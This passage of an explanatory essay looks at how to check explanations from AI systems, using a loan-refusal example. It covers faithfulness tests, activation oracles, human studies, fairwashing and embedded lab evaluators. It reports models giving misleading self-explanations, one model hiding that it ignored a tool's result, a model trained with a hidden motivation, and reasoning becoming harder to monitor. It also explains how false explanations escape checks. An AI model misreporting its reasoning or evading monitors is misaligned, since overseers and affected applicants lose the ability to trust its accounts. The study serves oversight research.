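In the loan case, the trace might include the line "debt payments take 50 percent of income, which is too high". The checker changes this to "30 percent of income, which is acceptable" and has the model continue from there. If the model now approves the loan, the written step affected the decision. If it still refuses, the step may have had no effect, or the model may have used the correct figure in the application, which it still has as input. The checker can tell these two cases apart by changing the figure in the application as well.

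Even a clear change shows only that the text can influence the answer. The postcode might also affect the answer without appearing in the trace, as the vendor's hidden inputs did when its network gave the three printed concepts a little weight.

One approach makes part of the reasoning faithful by design. Young cites Lyu and colleagues, whose system translates a question into a small computer program and then runs it to get the answer. For the bank, the model could read the application and write a formula, which ordinary software would then calculate. Anyone could check the calculation, but not why the model chose that formula. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program.

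### Predicting the next decision

Hint tests may become less useful as models improve, because researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The problem isn't universal yet, since hints still changed, on average, between 20 and 45 percent of answers in the models Young tested.

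Mayne and colleagues propose a different test. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. Another language model, the predictor, sees the refused application and the decision. It then has to guess the decision on a second application that differs slightly, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes:

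gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation removes 6 of every 20 mistakes, a gain of 30 percent. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most cases were short profiles of patients, employees or taxpayers, similar to loan applications, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. Perfect scores were impossible because models don't always repeat their own decisions. For Qwen3-32B, this variation alone would have limited the gain to 77.8 percent, and the measured gain was 35.6 percent.

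This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour. To test how much of it depends on the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 models fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the gains for the other four families fell by less. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Self-explanations did have an advantage in every family, but the unrelated model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a competent account of the problem, which another competent model is likely to approach in much the same way.

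Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve. When the task was to predict a person's income, changes in education and occupation, the kinds of fact a lender would most want to cite, produced more misleading explanations than changes in race, sex or age.

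The benefit may not carry over to less structured work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. For two Qwen models, one small and one very large, the ordinary self-explanations did not help predictors. The evidence is therefore stronger for explanations of decisions on loan forms than for explanations of why an agent sent a strange email.

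A checker who wants something more definite can ask the model what change would have reversed its decision. If the model writes "debts below 34 percent of income", the checker can rerun the application with that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such answers and found that larger models more often named changes that reversed their decisions. But when the prompt led the model to give a rationale first, the proposed changes became smaller and closer to what people would pick, but also less faithful. A bank that tuned its prompt until the letters read well could make them less faithful without realising it.

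*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied the same type of check to older models and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. It found no reason to trust free-form explanations more, which nobody can test this way.

### Training a model to report accurately

If self-explanations are only partly faithful, a developer might try to train the model to write more faithful ones. That requires examples of true explanations, which nobody has. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a method that picks out a word with a strong influence on how a model classifies a text, and then writes an explanation that names the word. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful". A model trained on them learns to reproduce the method's choices, including any mistakes.

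*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) focuses on descriptions of a model's internal representations and mechanisms. Its main hypothesis is that a model can learn to describe its own workings better than a different model can. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured is consistent with this hypothesis, although they tested explanations of decisions, not mechanisms.

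Another approach is to reward explanations that hold up when tested. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this approach suits reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and adjusts the weights towards higher scores. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model makes decisions, which changes during training. The developer therefore can't prepare a fixed set of correct explanations and has to recompute the reward from the model's current behaviour at every step. The paper also observes that models trained on fixed examples struggled to put into words the factors they had correctly identified as influential.

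Training can make explanations worse in a way that is hard to notice. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but led strong predictors to guess wrong more often than they did with no explanation. The models produced confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. A loan officer would probably prefer such statements to vaguer, less misleading ones.

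### Translating internal activity into text

A checker with white-box access can use a second model to describe a model's activations, rather than relying on what the model writes about itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced the current form of the activation oracle, a model that takes activations and a question as input and answers in ordinary language. In one test, oracles had to recover a secret word from models trained to hide it.

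*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles invent things and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because one may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Bauer and colleagues' improved training made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. Further training can also leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). So if an oracle doesn't mention the postcode, that is weak evidence that the postcode played no part.

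The oracle doesn't indicate how reliable its answers are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that the confidence figures the oracles gave when asked carried no useful information. Asking for twenty answers and counting how many agreed worked better. An even better method, if the checker can list the possible answers in advance, is to have the oracle score each one. A bank's examiner could often do this, since the sample refusal forms already list the usual reasons.

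Natural language autoencoders deal with the lack of correct answers differently. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both score higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The idea is that text must contain much of the information in the activation if it allows a good reconstruction. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

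One example shows how this can expose a false account. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a reader would have assumed the figure came from the tool. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and used that. A separate technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this interpretation. In the bank, the equivalent would be a letter that attributes a debt figure to the credit report when the model had estimated it from something else.

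The translations also contain many false statements. One translation, for a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in a text. But they could measure this only for claims about the input, because claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the text. One partial check is to edit the translation, convert it back into an activation and put that into the model. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation of a half-finished couplet, the rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

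In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the translations and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. This is a large relative improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85 percent of the time can't show that a model has no hidden motivation. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of pieces of text for each activation.

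These tools matter more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey argues that the risk that written reasoning becomes less informative makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. But Anthropic tries to corroborate what its translations suggest with independent methods before fully trusting them, so a regulator can hardly accept a translation alone as proof of why a model refused a loan.

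### What a checker could certify

A language model can easily satisfy a rule that requires a system only to state its reasons. Either a reasoning trace or a paragraph that the model writes afterwards would do. Some rules require the true reasons, as US law does when a lender refuses credit. A reasoning trace may be the best available evidence of those reasons, but its existence doesn't show that the reasons in it caused the refusal.

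A checker can test the reason given in a single letter by turning it into a prediction. Suppose the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal. The checker runs the original application twenty times, since the model's answers vary, and then twenty times with debts at 30 percent of income. If the model refuses the loan 19 times in the first set and approves it 18 times in the second, that is good evidence that lower debts would have secured the loan, whether or not the trace is faithful in other respects. A different postcode might have worked just as well, but the checker would have to test that separately.

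A checker can certify a rate for the system as a whole. A careful certificate might record that a given version of the model, with the bank's own prompt and settings, acknowledged a planted influence in 75 percent of the cases in which the influence changed the decision. It would also name the influences, the applications and the judge. The certificate wouldn't guarantee any particular letter. Mayne and colleagues likewise say that their own measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

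Such a certificate should lapse when the model changes. In Young's results, two DeepSeek models differed by 15 percentage points and two Qwen models by 12. The experiment with rationales showed that a new prompt can matter too, even if the weights stay the same. A bank that runs its own copy of the model can compare a hash of the weights with the one on the certificate, but a bank that rents its model depends on the supplier to announce every update.

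Repeating the test needn't cost much. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases, though running the tested models cost extra. A regulator could reasonably require the bank to repeat the test after every update, before it sends any letters based on the new version.

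## Whether people understand the explanation

A refusal letter can give the true reasons for a decision without helping the applicant understand it. Sweijs and Romansky consider explainability hard to measure because the same explanation can work well for one reader and badly for another.

### One printout, three readers

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant this explanation: "Compared with a typical successful applicant: debts −80 points, employment −60, inquiries −45." All three numbers accurately describe the scorecard. An engineer can check them against the weights to confirm that the scorecard ran correctly.

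A loan officer may add them up and conclude that the applicant is 185 points short of a loan. The applicant is only 63 points short of the pass mark, because typical successful applicants score well above it. The officer may also assume that fixing any one of the three problems would be enough, and advise the applicant to stay in the job for another five years. That would raise the score to 397, which is still too low for a loan.

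The line is nearly useless to the applicant. It gives neither the pass mark nor the typical applicant's debts, so nobody could work out from it that cutting debt payments to 34 percent of income would secure the loan.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, treats staff, the people affected and auditors as separate audiences who may need different levels of detail. It also says that people can use the reasons for a decision to challenge it or to change their behaviour and get a better result next time. These two uses could require different letters, because the applicant needs to see that the bank put their debts at 50 percent of income to challenge the refusal, but needs to know the target of 34 percent to qualify next time.

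Leue and colleagues' definition ties an explanation to a target group, a context and a goal. This makes explainability harder to measure, but once someone has specified the reader and the purpose, a checker can still give such readers a task and count how many succeed.

### Four tasks

| What the test measures | Task in the loan case | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An officer guesses the score of a new application | The model's output |
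| Noticing errors | An officer looks for a file in which the system counted rent as debt | A fault that the tester planted |
| Decision quality | An officer approves or refuses past applications, with and without the reasons | Whether those borrowers repaid |
| Action | An applicant picks a change that would secure the loan | A rerun of the changed application |

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's value for decision quality as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. If officers who see only the model's recommendation are right 70 percent of the time, and officers who also see its reasons are right 73 percent of the time, the value of the reasons is three percentage points. A tester who instead compared the second group with officers working alone would wrongly attribute the recommendation's help to the reasons.

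Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, included a human study. Their keyword search probably missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7 percent.

### Satisfied readers

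Asking people whether they liked an explanation is easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for invented retirees to claim US Social Security. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The third got useful ones, such as that this person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

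On ten new cases without help, the average error was 2.87 years for the group without explanations, 3.05 for the group with empty ones and 2.52 for the group with useful ones. The groups with empty and useful explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that explained the answers. The group with useful explanations clearly did better than the group with empty ones, but its advantage over the group without explanations was statistically significant only for the bonuses participants earned, not for the average error. In every group, people who did well on the test also tended to rate the practice session highly, so a satisfaction score may partly measure how easy people found the task.

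Explanations that people rate as more understandable can help them less. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Participants found explanations of what would have changed the AI's prediction less understandable, but these explanations improved their accuracy, while lists of the most important factors, the kind that refusal letters contain, did not.

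Readers may also rate an explanation lower when they are told its limits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of people who read more into explanations than they support, suggests that disclosing these limits can make an explanation's gaps more noticeable. Explanations got better ratings for detail when readers were also directed to information that answered their question. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and trust among 128 participants. A bank could present such a result as proof of explainability, although it would show only that people felt they understood.

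### A clear model can hide a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use readable models better. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two versions almost always made the same predictions for the test apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

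People who saw the two-factor formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

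Information overload seems to be the reason. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Participants also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model.

Rudin's case for readable models therefore needs a qualification. A loan officer using the three-term scorecard might predict its scores accurately and still approve an application on which someone had typed 5 percent instead of 50. A checker who tested only how well users predicted the scores would pass a system that made them worse at noticing errors.

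### Reasons make people agree

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Often it makes them accept more of both. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions, using an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant change.

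For the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the average does not show. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Explanations by human experts got higher ratings than the AI's own but did not lead to better decisions.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed a similar test for language models. They gave 125 high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems that most could not solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the answers. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

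| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (percent) | Wrong answers accepted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76 | 55 |
| A summary of the trace | 65 | 52 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers far more than of wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, even the fall from 53 to 47 percent could be due to chance. The study's design is more useful to a checker than its ranking of explanation types, because it includes a known number of wrong answers and measures acceptance of right and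 wrong answers separately.

### The average effect

The best recent summary is a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. It reports standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with explanations performed better than people given no advice, by 0.52. They performed only 0.09 better than people given AI advice without explanations, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants.

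If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54 percent of people without them, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect. The true effect may be smaller, since the studies with the lowest risk of bias found an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant, while those with the highest risk found 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Explanations of what would have changed the output, which did well in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, had an effect of −0.02.

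Experts don't necessarily benefit more from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed a study of dermatologists. Explanations did not improve on AI advice alone, but combining independent human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

Explanations may work better when people learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback on results, the combination was worse by 0.31. When they got both explanations and feedback, it was better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Loan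 officers are badly placed to benefit from feedback, because a default can take years to appear and refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

### Officers who would rather not know

These experiments mostly show people the explanation, but at work people may not look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's risk predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. Participants who learned of such a penalty were more likely to override the AI.

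Human oversight is also weak when the AI's advice is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI that had not been programmed for fairness as one that had. Instructions might help. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. A test for the bank should therefore use its real bonuses, instructions and time limits, because branch staff may not read an explanation that worked in a laboratory.

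### Proposals for a compliance metric

A regulator might prefer a number that it can calculate without recruiting anyone. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Sovrano and colleagues set out four requirements for such a metric:

- **Risk-focused:** it shows how far the explanations let someone assess risks to the rights and freedoms of the people affected.
- **Model-agnostic:** it works for every kind of AI system that the law covers.
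- **Goal-aware:** it adapts to what different readers need, in all the high-risk uses.
- **Intelligible and accessible:** the details of the metric are open, and others can reproduce its results.

In their survey, Sovrano and colleagues found that tests on people suit any model and any goal but are expensive and hard to reproduce. Formulas that compare an explanation with the model are easier to repeat, but they largely leave out what readers want to know. The closest compromise was a metric, proposed earlier by two of them, that scores a text by how well it could answer relevant questions, without using test subjects. It might give a high score to a ten-page letter that most applicants would not finish.

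Sovrano and colleagues conclude that different metrics may be needed for different roles. Leue and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the AI Act's rules too abstract to make specific metrics easy to define.

### One score or a test for each reader

A single score would let a regulator rank the hundreds of lenders it supervises, a bank learn before launch whether it would pass, and a rival laboratory repeat the calculation. But suppose 90 percent of engineers, 60 percent of loan officers and 15 percent of applicants succeed at their tasks with one system, while 55 percent of each group succeed with another. Both systems average 55 percent, even though a regulator that wants to protect applicants should strongly prefer the second. Giving applicants more weight would help, but someone would have to justify the weights.

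The alternative is a fixed test protocol for each use and each audience. IEEE 7001 already gives each audience its own scale, though it mostly checks that a function exists. For applicants, a protocol could work like this:

1. An outside body recruits people similar to the bank's applicants and gives them the refused applicant's details.
2. Half of them read the bank's letter, and half read a refusal without reasons.
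3. Each person picks one of four changes: debts down to 30 percent of income, six years in the job, only two inquiries, or a new savings account.
4. The tester reruns the application with each change. On the scorecard, only the first secures the loan, with a score of 417.

People who guess will be right about 25 percent of the time. If the letter raises this to 45 percent, the tester would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

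This test also catches some false explanations. The vendor's network scored people mainly by neighbourhood, so clearing the debts would add only 12 points. Readers who understood the letter perfectly would choose to lower their debts and fail the test, though they would get full marks on a quiz that asked them to repeat the three reasons.

Officers need a different test, in which one group sees the model's recommendations with reasons, the other sees them without, and some of the recommendations are wrong. This test is harder to run because detecting an effect as small as Haag's average of 0.09 with the same reliability would require about 1,900 officers in each group, more than most banks employ. A regulator could pool banks that use the same software, or test only for large harms. It should also choose the method of analysis in advance and not let the bank run the test alone, because the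 studies most open to bias reported the largest benefits.

A pass on a single score would show that the explanations reach a set level on a fixed measure, but not that any applicant understood one. The protocol would support a narrower and more useful finding, for example that 45 percent of people like this bank's applicants chose a change that would have worked, compared with 25 percent without the letter. That finding would apply only to the letter, model version and group of readers tested, so a translation would need its own test. Someone would also have to decide whether 45 percent is good enough, since more than half of the readers would still have chosen the wrong change. Between tests, the regulator could use the single score to detect when a new version of the letter is much harder to read.

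## Checking a system its owner keeps secret

Most tests of an explanation require running altered applications through the model or looking inside it. A bank may allow neither, perhaps because the model cost a lot to build, because applicants could learn to game it, or because the bank has something to hide. An applicant who has only the refusal letter can't tell which of these reasons applies.

### One letter can't expose a lie

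*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a secret system that gives false reasons for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. A rejected guest can see that their shoes are white but can't check whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears white shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose this kind of lie. Whatever the real reason, the service can invent a harmless rule that gives the same answer for this person, and explain that rule instead. Such rules are easy to find. Half of all possible harmless rules give the answer the service needs, because every one that refuses this applicant has an exact opposite that accepts them.

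Suppose the bank secretly refuses applicants from one neighbourhood, Eastside, if their debts exceed 35 percent of income, and refuses everyone else only if theirs exceed 45 percent. Two people apply, each with debts at 40 percent, three years in the job and three inquiries. Before explaining each decision, the software deletes the question about neighbourhood and keeps the branch the applicant went down. Le Merrer and Trédan describe this trick for decision trees.

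| Applicant | Decision | Rule given in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| From Eastside | Refused | The bank refuses applicants with debts above 35 percent |
| From elsewhere | Accepted | The bank accepts applicants with debts up to 45 percent |

Each letter fits its recipient's case, but if the two applicants compare letters, they will see that the two rules contradict each other for someone with debts at 40 percent. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two people who match on every permitted fact but get different decisions. They prove that any service whose decisions depend on a forbidden fact must have at least one such pair among its possible inputs.

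A real pair of applicants is weaker evidence than a theoretical one. The bank may have updated its scorecard between the two applications, or it may use a language model whose answers vary from run to run. The applicants also need to know every fact the bank is permitted to use, or the bank can point to one on which they differ. Most refusal letters don't state a rule. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" gives no limit, so an accepted applicant with the same debts but fewer inquiries doesn't contradict it.

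### How many pairs a checker needs

If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance that a random sample of n pairs includes no incoherent ones is (1 − p)^n. A checker needs about 4.6/p pairs to bring that chance down to 1 percent, so halving p doubles the number of pairs needed.

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated realistic shares using records of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and treated age, employment, sex and marital status, and being a foreigner as forbidden facts. They then changed these facts in customers' profiles and counted how often the prediction changed. The last row of the table is an invented case, and the pair counts come from the formula.

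| Change to the profile | Incoherent pairs (percent) | Pairs for 99 percent confidence | Pairs for 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden fact, set at random | 8.09 | 55 | 82 |
| All four, copied from another customer | 4.25 | 107 | 160 |
| Foreigner status only, copied | 2.27 | 201 | 301 |
| Sex and marital status only, copied | 0.27 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| A rarer effect | 0.01 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

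The paper gives 160 and 2,555 as the counts for 99 percent confidence, but they match 99.9 percent, an error that doesn't affect the argument. Random values exposed the most pairs, but they also create odd profiles that a service could detect as tests, much as the models built by Slack and colleagues detected LIME's altered copies. A service can also block anyone who sends too many queries.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user can hardly detect the lie in practice. This seems right for an applicant but too pessimistic for a regulator, whose software could send 2,555 pairs in an afternoon if the bank had to answer them. Serious discrimination is also easier to find. If the bank refused everyone from Eastside and accepted 60 percent of comparable applicants from elsewhere, six pairs would be enough. A test that finds no conflict is harder to interpret, because 107 pairs without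 one are evidence only against a conflict rate of about 4 percent or more.

### A respectable stand-in

The bank could publish one respectable rule that agrees with its secret model most of the time, instead of inventing a rule for each applicant. Researchers call this fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it with LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for short rule lists that closely imitate a black box but treat groups more equally than it does.

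Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them from Eastside. The bank's network accepts 30 percent of the Eastside applicants and 60 percent of the others, a gap of 30 points. The published rule would accept 40 and 50 percent, a gap of 10 points. The bank could still truthfully advertise the rule as a 90 percent accurate explanation, because the rule could match the network on 900 of the 1,000 decisions, differing only on 50 Eastside applicants whom the network refused and 50 others whom it accepted.

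In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such stand-ins also work for people outside the group they were built to answer, and that they can transfer from one black box to another. They therefore expect detection to be difficult. They propose measuring how much a dishonest provider could understate unfairness, by calculating the range of unfairness among all explanations that closely imitate the model. In the example, a rule that agrees with 90 percent of decisions could show a gap between 10 and 50 points. At 98 percent agreement, the range narrows to between 26 and 34, so a regulator could limit the deception by requiring a closer match. But a short, readable rule may not reach 98 percent.

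A checker can also compare the stand-in's errors across groups. Here, all 50 errors for Eastside are applicants the network refused but the rule would have approved, and all 50 for everyone else are applicants the network approved but the rule would have refused. In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector on such differences, which they found to be significantly larger in deliberately fairwashed explanations than in honest ones. The detector needs the network's real decisions, sorted by group, which an applicant doesn't have.

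A subtler version is possible in letters to individual applicants. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, rather than as a member of the favoured group. Both statements might be true. A checker who only reran the application with double the income would pass the letter.

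### What code, weights and training records add

The bank can hide less from a checker who can inspect the system. The code shows which fields reach the model and whether a second model takes over when an application looks like a test. With the weights, the checker can run a private copy, so the bank can't limit the queries or see which ones are tests. The checker could take all 10,000 of last year's applications, change only the neighbourhood in each, and count the decisions that flip. Training records show how the system was developed, such as which models the bank rejected and whether someone trained the explanation component to imitate old refusal letters.

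Even complete access doesn't make every program checkable. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

1. Suppose an inspector had a tool that could always tell whether a program discriminates against Eastside.
2. Someone takes an unrelated program and writes a new one that first runs it and, if it ever finishes, refuses everyone from Eastside and accepts everyone else.
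3. The new program discriminates only if the unrelated program finishes.
4. The tool could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a checker may still be able to settle the matter for one particular program. If the bank's scorecard accepts whole numbers from 0 to 50 years, 0 to 100 percent and 0 to 20 inquiries, it has 108,171 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in moments. A typical scoring network also always finishes running, so the theorem doesn't prevent checking it, but it has too many possible inputs to try. With 24 fields of ten values each, trying every combination at a billion a second would take about 32 million years.

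A maker can write a program so that its important properties are easy to check. If the scoring function receives only job, debts and inquiries, it can't use neighbourhood directly, whatever the weights are. A checker can confirm this by reading a few lines of code, though one of the three fields may still be correlated with neighbourhood. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that designers should plan for checking from the start.

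The most rigorous form of such checking is formal verification. Someone states a property mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the code has that property for every input the statement covers. Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

A bank could use such proofs to show that the ordinary software around its model logs every decision before sending a letter, or always prints the three largest terms in order. Proving that the network itself "refuses people for sensible reasons" would require a mathematical definition of that phrase, which nobody has. Some claims about a network are exact enough to prove, such as "higher debts never raise the score", but the proofs get much harder as networks grow. Even a proof of that claim wouldn't establish that the unit labelled "debt burden" responds only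 to debts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two of the largest AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave the usual reasons for secrecy, that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified.

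The first results of the arrangement show that evaluators can publicly disagree with the company, but that readers have to trust them for much of the reasoning. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its announcement.

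OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as offering access to source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training), depending on the evaluation. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

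The published terms support that criticism. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks and can read raw chains of thought, but their access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

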